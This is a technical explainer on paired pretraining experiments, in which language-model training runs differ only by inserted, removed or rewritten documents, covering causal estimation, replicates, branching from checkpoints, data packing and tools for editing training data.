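# Paired pretraining runs that differ only in inserted or removed documents

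## What a paired pretraining experiment compares

A paired pretraining experiment tests how a particular set of documents affects a language model. Researchers carry out a pair of training runs with the same recipe, the same random choices and the same data in the same order, except that the documents appear in only one run's data. The treated run is the one for which the researchers inserted or removed the documents, and the control run uses the unchanged data. If nothing else differs, any difference between the finished models is an effect of the documents.

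Some experiments test what a model retains of particular texts. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted book passages, biographies and benchmark questions, because training on such text raises problems of copyright, privacy and inflated test scores. Other experiments test whether documents change how a model behaves in general. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the text used late in training to see whether gender bias would fall. The two questions require different amounts of evidence, and a design that answers one well can be nearly useless for the other.

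### How documents become a trained model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 130,000 entries. Pretraining is the long first phase of training. It starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and runs through a very large body of text. At each token, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable.

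The text comes as documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and court judgments. Documents vary in length but the network takes input of a fixed length, so the program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into equal sequences, a step called packing. A batch is the group of sequences that the program processes before each weight update. For the Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 predicted tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens per update. They made 143,000 updates, for a total of roughly 300 billion tokens. A 500-token document is about one four-thousandth of one such batch.

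The initial weights and the data order, meaning the order in which the model trains on the text, are chosen randomly in this procedure. The program derives these choices from a number called a seed, so using the same seed again gives the same choices. Changing the seed can change the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolyPythias* that the Pythia code shuffles documents before packing them, so a new seed produces sequences that exist in no other run.

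During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at given steps. Pythia has 154 per model. If a checkpoint also holds the internal state of the optimiser, the rule that computes the updates, researchers can resume training from it. This creates a branch run, which starts from the middle of another run instead of from random weights.

Pretraining now usually has a second, much shorter stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), calls this stage mid-training and says it is meant to add knowledge and repair weak spots. For OLMo 2, according to the inventory in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the first stage drew on web pages, code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedias. Mid-training reused a filtered part of this data and added instructions, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and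 selected mathematics. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually through a combination of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

### What researchers measure

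The basic measurement on a document is its log-likelihood. For a document d with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the mean log-likelihood per token under a model M is

L(d) = (1/n) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that M gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. The values are negative, and a value nearer to zero means that the model predicts the document better. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

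A document's gain is its mean log-likelihood per token under the treated run minus that under the control run. If a document scores −2.50 under the control run and −2.46 under the treated run, its gain is 0.04 nats per token, which makes each token about 4% more probable on geometric average (e^0.04 ≈ 1.04). Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured a gain of similar size. They inserted a 194-token passage once into the training of a small model. Fifty updates later, the passage's gain was 0.039 nats per token relative to a model that had received another passage in the same place. This makes the whole passage about 1,900 times more probable, but it does not imply that the model can recite the text.

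Memorisation has several definitions. Under one common definition, a model has memorised a string if it continues the string correctly when given the opening tokens. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, object that a short or simple string may pass this test without having been in the training data. They instead use counterfactual memorisation, the causal effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. For controlled studies of memorisation, researchers often plant canaries in the training data and test the model for them afterwards. Canaries are distinctive texts, such as an invented sentence containing a random number. Membership inference instead starts with a finished model and a document, and the task is to decide whether the training data contained that document.

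### The outcome that no single run shows

Statisticians describe cause and effect with potential outcomes, and Lesci and colleagues apply the notation to language models. Let Y be any measurement on the finished model, such as the log-likelihood of a contract or the share of questions that the model refuses to answer. Y(1) is the value of Y after training with the documents, and Y(0) is its value after training without them. The effect of the documents is

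τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

Every training run either contains the documents or does not, so every run reveals one of the two values and leaves the other unknown.

In medicine the missing value can never be observed, because a patient who took the drug cannot go back and not take it. A training run is a computer program, so researchers can start again from the same weights and feed in the same batches without the documents. The second run supplies the missing value to the extent that everything else stayed the same. Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, and used a cryptographic hash to check that the weights of the paired runs were bit-for-bit identical up to step 199.

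The effect may still depend on the seed. Writing s for the seed and the other chance elements of a run, the effect in one particular run is

τ(s) = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s),

and the effect of the documents under the recipe in general is the average of τ(s) over many values of s. Lesci and colleagues draw this line between memorisation in a specific model and memorisation averaged over training runs, which they regard as a property of the architecture. Either can be the right target. A publisher who suspects that one released model absorbed its books cares about τ(s) for that model. A developer who must decide whether to keep a data source in future models needs the average.

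### Why other released models cannot fill the gap

It is tempting to save the cost of a second run and to borrow the missing value from some other model whose data lacked the documents. Suppose that model A trained with them and the unrelated model B without. The difference between the two then splits into two parts:

Y_A(1) − Y_B(0) = [Y_A(1) − Y_A(0)] + [Y_A(0) − Y_B(0)].

The first bracket is the effect of the documents. The second is the difference the models would show even if neither had trained on them, and the comparison gives no way to measure it. It will rarely be small. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) note in *DataDecide* that off-the-shelf models vary in data, optimiser and modelling decisions all at once. If the documents are legal opinions that only Olmo 3's data contain, and Olmo 3 beats Pythia on legal questions, the opinions are one possible reason, and Olmo 3's training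 on nearly twenty times as many tokens is another. Asking more legal questions measures the sum of the two brackets more precisely but does not separate them.

Comparing documents within one released model has a related weakness, because documents in the training data differ from those outside it in ways that affect how predictable they are. Wei and colleagues give the example that a model may reproduce a sentence because it is simple or because it occurred many times in training, and it is hard to tell which from observation alone. This problem affected membership inference research on a large scale. Many benchmarks used older documents as members and newer ones as non-members. Das and colleagues showed that classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on several of them, a result recounted in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and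 colleagues, 2026). The classifiers presumably relied on differences in topic and style.

Some methods estimate the missing value from one existing run. Lesci and colleagues use validation texts, which the model never trained on, as the comparison group when the choice and order of training texts were random. This estimates average effects over a batch, and only for what the shuffling randomised, but it does not measure how a set of documents changed the model as a whole. Influence functions approximate how the weights would shift if one text were absent, but they require a convex loss and a fully converged model. Language models satisfy neither condition, so the estimates can be badly biased.

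### Documents as replicates and runs as replicates

A replicate is one independent trial of the treatment, and the number of replicates determines how much of a result could be due to chance. Paired runs produce many numbers, so it is easy to count the wrong thing as a replicate.

In an experiment on retention, a researcher might sort 40 cooking recipes into 20 pairs of similar length and difficulty. For each pair, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which recipe goes into the training data and which is held out. Suppose that after training one treated and one control run, the planted recipe has the higher gain in 17 of the 20 pairs. If it made no difference which recipe went in, each comparison would be a fair coin toss, and 17 or more successes out of 20 would occur about once in 780 attempts. One pair of runs is enough to conclude that planting a recipe made a difference, because the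 treatment took place 20 times within it, with each document as a replicate. Banaei and colleagues randomized 7,814 pairs of documents this way in a rerun of OLMo 2's mid-training.

The held-out recipes are essential because training on 20 recipes may make the model slightly better at recipes in general, which would raise the gain on held-out recipes too. Subtracting the held-out partner's gain from the planted recipe's gain removes this shared improvement.

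Suppose the researcher plants several thousand forum posts whose writers apologise a lot, and asks whether the model becomes more apologetic on unrelated subjects. The researcher again trains one treated model and one control, and gives each the same 5,000 prompts. The treated model apologises in 12% of its answers and the control in 10%. In a standard test that treats the prompts as the sample, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points and the difference is highly significant. But the forum posts were added to only one training run. Each model's 5,000 answers come from a single set of weights, and another seed might have produced a more or less apologetic model without any forum posts. Magnusson and colleagues found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models trained with the same recipe could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most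 of their benchmarks. If apology rates vary as much, two independent runs of the same recipe will often differ by 2 or 3 points.

A little algebra shows why further prompts do not help. With R pairs of runs and m prompts per model, the variance of the average difference is approximately

σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/(R × m).

Here σ²(run) is the variance of the underlying difference from one pair to the next, and σ²(prompt) is the variance that comes from the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. Adding prompts shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. With R = 1 the researcher cannot estimate σ²(run), because estimating a variance requires at least two differences. For a question about the behaviour of the whole model, the replicate is the run, or the pair if its runs share a seed.

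Speck and Shepard trained 32 models, four conditions at each of eight seeds, and compared conditions within each seed. They treated the sample size as eight, even though they scored general performance on 512 held-out windows of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens. They had to do the same for the planted passages, because each condition had only one, which left nothing to average within a run. After fifty updates, the gain was positive at all eight seeds for both passages tested. They could no longer detect it by the end of training, but for one passage the study could not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.08 nats, twice the size of the original effect.

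One set of scores can bear on both questions. In the recipe experiment, the comparison between planted and held-out recipes rests on 20 coin tosses. Whether the planted recipes also raised scores on the held-out ones is a question about the whole run, so the sample size is one, however many held-out recipes the researcher scores.

### What open training runs made possible

To build a pair, researchers need the training data, both to repeat the training and to check that the data doesn't already contain the documents they plan to insert. They also need the code and settings, as well as the data order, so that every batch they did not mean to change arrives at the same step in both runs. To start partway through training, they need checkpoints too. Most public models come without these materials. *Puro-2B* (2026) calls a release open-weight if it lacks the exact corpus, sample order and training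 state, and open-recipe if it includes enough of the data, code and intermediate results for others to inspect and reproduce the run.

The Pythia suite made much of this available in 2023. Its models come in many sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order, and a script rebuilds every batch. AI2 released *OLMo* in 2024 with more than 500 checkpoints and tools for looking up the data used at each training step, and later released OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Other suites supply repeated runs or contrasts that few groups could afford. PolyPythias adds nine more seeds at each of five model sizes, DataDecide covers 25 corpora with three seeds each, and Hubble includes pairs of models trained with and without planted text. A released run can also serve as the control, and Banaei and colleagues had to train only the treated run because they used AI2's own run as the control.

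Cost is still the main obstacle to running these experiments. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their largest model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices. Pretraining itself took more than 44 of those days, and mid-training took about a day and a half.

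## Choosing what to change and where in training to start

A training run normally has a fixed number of tokens, so any text that researchers add replaces other text. If they remove text, they have to fill the gap or shorten the run. A pair of runs therefore measures the difference between the text in the treated run and whatever occupies the same space in the control run, so researchers need to choose the control text just as carefully.

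### Placebo text and random removal

Suppose researchers replace 50 million tokens of ordinary web pages with the forum posts from the previous section, whose writers apologise a lot, and the treated model turns out more apologetic than the control. The posts are also more informal and personal than the web pages, and their writers address other people directly. These differences might make a model more apologetic even if the posts contained no apologies.

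To isolate the apologies, researchers can train a further run on placebo text, which matches the planted documents in everything except the property under study. Here the placebo would be posts of similar length from the same forums, on the same subjects, by writers who do not apologise. If Y is the rate of apologies in the model's answers, the full effect splits into two parts:

Y(apologetic posts) − Y(web pages) = [Y(apologetic posts) − Y(plain posts)] + [Y(plain posts) − Y(web pages)].

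The first bracket is the effect of the apologies, and the second is the effect of forum posts in general. Researchers who can do only two runs and are interested in the apologies should compare the apologetic posts with the plain ones and skip the run on unchanged data.

A removal needs a companion run that loses the same amount of text, chosen at random from the same sources. That run shows how much a model changes just from losing that much text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did not report such a run in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, which tested whether a model answers a factual question correctly because its training data contain documents about that fact. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then grouped trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in C4 (1 to 10,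 10 to 100 and so on), drew 100 questions from each group and deleted all the relevant documents for those questions. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the question's main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace.

The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and Kandpal and colleagues trained a second model from scratch on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did poorly and differed little on questions that had few.

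The researchers did not replace the deleted documents, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. To allow for this, they compared the models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a weaker model would do worse on those questions too. The pattern across groups doesn't separate the effect of missing facts from a general decline, which would also appear mainly on the well-documented questions because a model has no accuracy to lose on questions it cannot answer. The drop was probably too large for a general decline to explain all of it, but how much came from the missing facts is unknown. A third model, trained on C4 without a random 30%, would have given an estimate. The search for relevant documents was also imprecise. When the researchers checked one document for each of 300 questions by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer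 the question and another 27% contained something useful.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, controlled a removal more tightly. They studied an uncommon English construction in which a singular article goes with a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". It occurred in 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances in their corpus of about 100 million words. They removed all 2,448 and repeated other utterances to restore the original token count. For each version of the corpus, they trained small models from scratch with three seeds.

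The test had 2,027 sentences with the construction, none from the training data. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, while those trained without any detected examples of the construction still passed 47%.

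Misra and Mahowald suspected that the models had generalised from more common phrases in which a plural measure behaves like a singular, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". They removed 62,744 such utterances along with the original 2,448, and the construction became 36.5% less likely on average. Their largest removal, which balanced how often adjectives and numerals follow "a" or "an", took out 571,874 utterances, or about 5% of the corpus. For comparison, they made a random removal of the same size that left all the related phrases in place. Models trained on that corpus did almost as well as models trained with only the construction removed, so the loss of data could not explain the other results. The random removal was about nine times as large as the removal of measure phrases, which made it a demanding comparison for that result.

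Another version kept the words of each example but scrambled their order, as in "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on it passed 43% of the tests on the correct construction, close to the 47% for models trained with the examples removed. The examples seem to have helped mainly through their word order and hardly at all through their vocabulary, although three seeds are too few to conclude much from a 4-point gap.

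A removal also depends on how well the search finds the documents. Misra and Mahowald's search pattern found 17 of 18 examples in a hand-checked sample, so a few missed examples could still have taught the models the construction. They tested this by adding 300 scrambled examples to an otherwise normal corpus. The models became no better at the scrambled order, so a similar number of missed examples probably would not have taught them the construction.

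### How close the replacement should be

Random text is too crude a comparison for some questions, though it is right for others. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reran short stretches of OLMo 2's training to test how models pick up facts such as the capital of France. They replaced each document in the stretch that mentioned both "France" and "Paris" with a document from the next stretch of the training data. In more than 96% of cases, the replacement had exactly the same number of tokens.

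They also varied the replacement. One version used unrelated documents, and another used documents about the same kind of relation but without the particular pair of names, such as a page about another country's capital. Both lowered accuracy on the target facts by a similar amount, so text about capitals in general did not make up for the missing text about the specific pair. The unrelated documents alone could not have shown this, because replacing pages about Paris with pages about gardening removes both the fact and the subject of geography.

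Their experiments with school and exam questions are harder to interpret for this reason. They used a keyword-based ranking to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question and replaced them with the lowest-ranked documents. On SciQ, a set of science questions, this changed 15.4% of the documents in the stretch, and the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the target questions fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. The lowest-ranked documents presumably contain very little science, so the drop combines the loss of particular answers with the loss of scientific text in general. Separating the two would require using science documents on other topics as the replacements.

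### Rewriting words in place

Researchers can also keep the documents and change some of their words. This keeps the subjects, sources and lengths nearly the same, which avoids many of the differences that swapping whole documents would introduce.

The best-known early case is the pronoun swap in Pythia. Biderman and colleagues restarted training from a checkpoint and repeated the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the run, for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the text and its order the same but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of the run.

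They measured the result with WinoBias, a set of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model chose "him" or "her" to refer to one of the occupations. A score of 1 meant it always chose the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 meant no bias. The score fell in every branch, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probability of a stereotyping sentence with that of a less stereotyping one. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of general text prediction, was only marginally worse.

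The swap weakened the link between gender and particular occupations, but it also made feminine pronouns much more common everywhere. A model that always answered "her" would match the stereotype for stereotypically female occupations and contradict it for male ones. If the test has equal numbers of both, that model would score 0.5 and appear unbiased, even though it had learned nothing new about occupations. Always answering "her" would not produce a score below 0.5 on such a test, so the result for the largest model is stronger evidence than the others. As a placebo, researchers could change the same number of pronouns in documents that mention no occupation.

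Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the swap on OLMo 2 in a way that removes part of the ambiguity. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation for which the model showed bias. In some runs they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones for stereotypically male occupations, and in others they changed feminine pronouns to masculine ones for stereotypically female occupations. Bias fell with both swaps and at both model sizes, in three runs per condition. A general rise in feminine pronouns cannot explain the drop in the runs that made pronouns masculine. The test sets were small, though, with between 18 and 91 sentence pairs.

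Small edits can still change word frequencies more than larger ones do. Nadkarni and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two texts use every token equally often and 1 if they share no tokens. In the one-billion-parameter model's data, the switch to feminine pronouns altered 0.6% of the tokens and gave a divergence of 0.021. Replacing whole documents that mentioned both halves of a fact altered 6.1% of the tokens in another stretch of the data but gave a divergence of only 0.011. The pronoun edits all shifted the frequencies of a few very common words in the same direction, whereas the differences between whole documents partly cancelled out. Researchers who choose rewriting because it seems gentler should therefore compare word frequencies before they train.

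### The cost of a full run and of a branch

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter and token when the model makes its predictions, and four when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens needs about

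6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

A branch covering the last tenth of a 100-billion-token run trains on 10 billion tokens and needs 6 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations. Biderman and colleagues used 4,830 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s to train the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 300 billion tokens. At that rate, the full run would take about 1,600 GPU-hours and the branch about 160.

Two full runs take 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and two branches from an existing checkpoint take a tenth of that. If no suitable checkpoint exists, the researchers have to train the shared part themselves, which takes another 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The whole experiment then takes 6.6 × 10²⁰, a little over half the compute of two full runs.

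With a released checkpoint, the compute for one pair of runs from scratch would be enough for ten pairs of branches that each cover the last tenth of training. Because all ten pairs would start from the same weights, they would show only how much the effect varies with chance during that last tenth, and their average effect would be specific to that checkpoint. Supporting a claim about the recipe in general would require branches from several independently trained models or full runs with several seeds.

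### Resuming training correctly

Adam, the optimiser that Biderman and colleagues used for Pythia, keeps running averages of recent gradients, which indicate the direction to move each weight. If researchers load only the weights, those averages restart from zero and the first updates differ from those in the original run. Two branches that both start this way can still be compared fairly with each other, but neither continues the original training, so the released final model cannot serve as their control.

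The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also matters. It usually rises briefly at the start of training and then declines. A branch that starts with a higher rate than the original run had at that point may exaggerate the effect the documents would have had in that run. Nadkarni and colleagues kept the optimiser state, the learning rate and the rest of its schedule the same as in OLMo 2 at the point where they branched.

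Even with the correct schedule, the same documents may have different effects at different branch points. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak, which puts it at about 11% of the peak when the shorter pronoun branches began and just under 20% when the longer one began. A document that appears later changes the weights less, but the model also has less training left in which to lose what it learned. An effect measured in the last tenth of training may therefore differ from one measured in the middle.

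### What a branch cannot show

The two branches of a pair share all the training before the checkpoint they start from, so comparing them can't measure the effect of that earlier training. This is no problem if the documents are new to the model. Researchers often write about invented people, places or events because the checkpoint cannot have already trained on those facts.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training OLMo on its original corpus, with the batches in their original order, and inserted 120 descriptions of fictional knowledge at chosen steps. They put the fictional text at the front of the training sequences in a batch and cut the same number of tokens from the end of each sequence. In one condition the model received the same text ten times, once every 100 steps. In another it received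 the text only once, and in a third it received paraphrases. As training continued, they measured how the probability of key phrases in test sentences rose and fell.

Comparing one exposure with ten keeps the type of text constant, so it tells us more about repetition than a comparison with ordinary web text would. But Chang and colleagues gave the first 40 descriptions to the paraphrase condition, so comparing schedules also means comparing different descriptions. Choosing those 40 at random would have protected against one condition getting descriptions that were easier to learn.

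Removal is much less suited to a branch. If the shared part of training already contains the documents, taking them out of the last stretch tests only what the final exposures add. Nadkarni and colleagues saw something like this when they removed every document that mentioned both halves of a fact from a stretch of 150 or 500 steps. The models learned fewer of the target facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. They mention documents from earlier batches as one possible reason. Misra and Mahowald could not have used a branch, because they asked what a model learns about a construction absent from its training data.

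The pronoun swap has a less obvious problem of the same kind. Biderman and colleagues used versions of Pythia trained for 300 billion tokens on a corpus without near-duplicates. That corpus contains only 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times. Both branches began during the second pass, after the models had already trained on every edited document with its original pronouns. The experiment therefore tested whether altered text can offset an existing bias, not whether it would have prevented the bias.

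A late branch also misses abilities and habits that form early. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters began to give non-random answers to test questions after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The models learned grammatical gender between steps 100 and 1,000 and abruptly shifted towards male words at the same time. The shorter pronoun branches started around step 133,000. To find out whether balanced text would have stopped the shift towards male words, researchers would have to change the data from the first few hundred steps.

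Branches that start early and stop soon afterwards have the opposite weakness, because an early effect may no longer be detectable by the end of training, as with Speck and Shepard's inserted passages. Nadkarni and colleagues, for example, changed only stretches within the first 6,000 steps and evaluated the models as soon as each stretch ended. The only way to find out whether an early effect lasts is to continue both branches on identical data.

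### Reusing a released run as the control

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 210 billion tokens, replacing 1.8% of the text with material for their experiments. They used AI2's own OLMo-2-1B as the baseline instead of training a control themselves. By the formula above, a second run of that length would have taken about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations.

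The released run has to match the treated run in every setting that affects training, including the initial weights, tokeniser, batch size, optimiser settings, learning-rate schedule and the order of all the text that researchers did not mean to change. Bordt and Pawelczyk kept AI2's learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 steps, then lowered the rate to zero over the last 10,000 because they trained on far fewer tokens than AI2 had. AI2's checkpoints are directly comparable to theirs up to step 90,000, but a control for the finished model also needs the 10,000-step decline, on unmodified data. This takes about a tenth of the compute of a full run.

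Models with the same name can have different training settings, so the name is not enough to establish a match. Biderman and colleagues released a preliminary set of Pythia models and replaced it in March 2023 with a retrained set. Three sizes used batches of 4 million tokens in the first set and 2 million in the second. For the two largest models, the learning rate ended at zero in the first set and at 10% of its peak in the second. If an experiment took its settings from one set and its control from the other, the estimated effect would include these differences. The seed has to match too. For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues released the prepared data for each seed with the checkpoints, so any of those runs, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, can serve as a control.

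Perfectly matched runs may still give different results. Nadkarni and colleagues saw this when they repeated the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint, and they attribute it to the way training is spread over many processors. They therefore trained on the modified and unmodified data three or five times each and compared the averages.

Their figures also show that reusing a run can give misleading results if researchers choose the test questions based on its answers. For the seven-billion-parameter model, they selected questions that it had first answered correctly at a given checkpoint, so its accuracy on them was 100% by definition. When they trained the same stretch again on unmodified data, average accuracy was between 78% and 85%, depending on the benchmark, because the selection had favoured questions that the first run happened to get right. If they had used the original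 run as the control, they would have wrongly attributed this loss of 15 to 22 points to the removed documents. Researchers can avoid this by choosing their questions before they see the released run's scores. If the research question depends on what the model had learned by a certain step, they need at least one fresh run on the unmodified stretch.

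## Building two data streams that match everywhere else

After choosing which documents to insert and which text to replace, researchers have to edit the training data without altering the rest of it. Packing makes this difficult because one extra document can change nearly all of the sequences.

### How one document shifts everything after it

Suppose a corpus has four documents and the network takes sequences of eight tokens. Document A has 5 tokens, B has 6, C has 4 and D has 9. Each count includes the end-of-text token, a special token that marks where a document ends. Packing gives these sequences:

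- Sequence 1: A1–A5, B1–B3
- Sequence 2: B4–B6, C1–C4, D1
- Sequence 3: D2–D9

Now the researchers add a three-token document X between A and B:

- Sequence 1: A1–A5, X1–X3
- Sequence 2: B1–B6, C1–C2
- Sequence 3: C3–C4, D1–D6
- Sequence 4: D7–D9, then whatever comes next

Only three tokens are new, but every sequence has changed. The model also predicts some tokens from different contexts. In the original data it predicts D3 from D2 alone, while in the new data it predicts D3 from C3, C4, D1 and D2. In a real corpus the shift would continue to the end of training, adding chance differences to every batch and making a small effect of X harder to detect. Deleting a document causes the same problem by shifting later tokens the other way. If X had exactly eight tokens, the later sequences would have their original contents, but each would come one place later.

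Overwriting instead of adding fixes this. If X replaces B1–B3, only sequence 1 changes.

GPT-NeoX, the training library behind Pythia and Hubble, makes the problem worse because it shuffles documents before packing them. It stores a corpus as one file of tokens and another of document boundaries. When training starts, the code in *gpt2_dataset.py* builds three lists from the document lengths, the sequence length and the seed. The first is a random order of the documents, the second gives the document and position at which each packed sequence begins, and the third is a random order of the packed sequences. The design comes from NVIDIA's Megatron library, which explains the lists in two documentation pages, *datasets package* and *core.datasets.gpt_dataset*.

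Adding one document to the document list and shuffling with the same seed generally produces a completely different order, so the documents have new neighbours and the two runs differ from the first batch onwards. Swapping a document for a longer one keeps the order but still moves every later boundary.

In *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from 546 domains, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend fixing the order of the packed sequences. To do this, they fix the tokeniser, sequence length and seed, and use a loader whose order does not depend on the number of processors. These settings reproduce a stream from the same corpus, but they cannot align two corpora that differ by a document. For that, researchers have to build the control run's packed sequences first and make their changes inside them.

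### Splicing a text into a gap

For Hubble, Wei and colleagues began with the control run's 2,048-token sequences, in training order. To insert one copy of a text, they picked a sequence at random, then a gap between two documents within it. They put the text there with end-of-text tokens around it, as for any other document. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the inserted text, so the next sequence started where it had before.

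A planted text in Hubble therefore looks much like an ordinary short document, with unrelated text around it. But packing often splits an ordinary document across two sequences, while Wei and colleagues never split a planted one and put at most one in each sequence. The model always trained on the whole planted text at once, which may make it slightly easier to memorise than an ordinary document.

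The method suits short texts, because a planted text can't be longer than a sequence. A sequence that falls entirely inside one long document has no gap to use. Splicing moves the documents after the gap to later positions and drops some text. Unless the recipe prevents it, the model can also use the planted text as context when it predicts what follows.

### Replacing whole sequences

Banaei and colleagues planted documents of very different lengths, including full scientific papers, so they replaced whole sequences, which they call chunks. OLMo 2's mid-training uses chunks of 4,096 tokens. A document of n tokens takes up

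k = ⌈n / 4,096⌉

consecutive chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 9,000-token paper needs three chunks, or 12,288 tokens, which leaves 3,288 tokens of space at the end of the third. The researchers filled such space with text from the original chunk, so a short post did not displace 4,096 tokens.

They spread the copies evenly over training but put none in the first or last 1%. If another document already occupied a position, the copy went to the next free one. This moved 25 copies, by at most 359 positions.

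The researchers then had to make AI2's loader deliver the edited chunks in the right order. AI2's files contain 12,570,760 chunks, and the run uses the first 12,212,224 after shuffling. They wrote only those chunks to new files. The loader shuffles any files it reads, so the shorter list would have come out in a different order. Instead of changing the loader, they worked out the new order in advance and arranged the chunks to compensate. For example, if the model should train on chunks P, Q and R in that order, and the loader will read slot 3, then slot 1, then slot 2, P goes in slot 3, Q in slot 1 and R in slot 2.

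Every planted document starts at the beginning of a chunk, while ordinary documents can start anywhere. Banaei and colleagues later scored documents in windows that also start at the first token, so the context in testing matches the context in training. They note that this makes the planted documents easier to detect than if they had been packed normally.

### What each method disturbs

The two studies inserted similar amounts of text but spread it very differently. The Hubble figures are from its 100-billion-token runs.

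| | Wei and colleagues | Banaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per sequence | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Sequences changed | 818,000 (1.67%) | 24,081 of 12,212,224 (0.197%) |
| Tokens planted | 79.9 million (0.08%) | 67.3 million (0.135%) |
| Planted tokens per changed sequence | about 98 | about 2,800 |
| Changed sequences per batch | about 17 of 1,024 | about 1 of 512 |

Hubble changed a far larger share of sequences, but about 95% of the text in each changed sequence is still ordinary. Each batch has an average of 17 planted texts in random positions, so the chance that a batch contains none is about e⁻¹⁷, or 1 in 24 million. Almost certainly, all 48,000 batches differ between the treated and control runs. In the 500-billion-token runs, where the average is 3.4 per batch, about one batch in 30 would be identical.

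In the OLMo 2 study, 12,414 copies went into a run of 23,852 batches, so at least 11,438 batches, nearly half, are the same in both runs. Leaving many batches untouched makes errors easier to find, while scattering short texts widely more closely resembles how personal details or test questions appear in web data.

Researchers should also search the text they overwrite for their test documents before training. Banaei and colleagues found only after training that some displaced chunks contained earlier versions of Wikipedia pages they were using as test documents. The control model had trained on this text and the treated model had not. The overlap affected 49 test documents, including 17 planted and 13 held-out documents from the pairs. It showed no consistent direction, so it probably added noise without favouring either group.

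### Tools for editing the data

Wei and colleagues edited Hubble's token files with a collection of scripts, which they later combined into a toolkit. The toolkit, described in *TokenSmith* (2025), lets researchers search, inspect, sample, edit and export data in Megatron's format, from Python or a visual interface. It suits GPT-NeoX experiments in which researchers need to see which tokens a training sequence contains before they change it. Wei and colleagues also released the index files that link each sequence in Hubble's training order to its tokens.

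Bordt and Pawelczyk released pretrain-experiments, a Python package for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. According to its documentation, *Pretrain Experiments*, the package starts from an existing checkpoint, inserts texts or tokens at exact positions in the data, continues training and runs the chosen tests. One settings file specifies all these steps. To produce the control run, researchers repeat the process without the insertions.

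The package relies on modified versions of AI2's training code. AI2 has marked its original *OLMo* repository as inactive and directs users to a successor, OLMo-core. To repeat an older run, researchers should use a fixed version of the old code, as Banaei and colleagues did, and a saved copy of the software environment.

### Checking that the planted text is new

A held-out document should appear zero times in the training data, and a document planted once should appear exactly once. If the corpus already contains copies, both counts are higher by an unknown amount. The experiment then measures the effect of an additional exposure, which can differ a good deal from the effect of the first.

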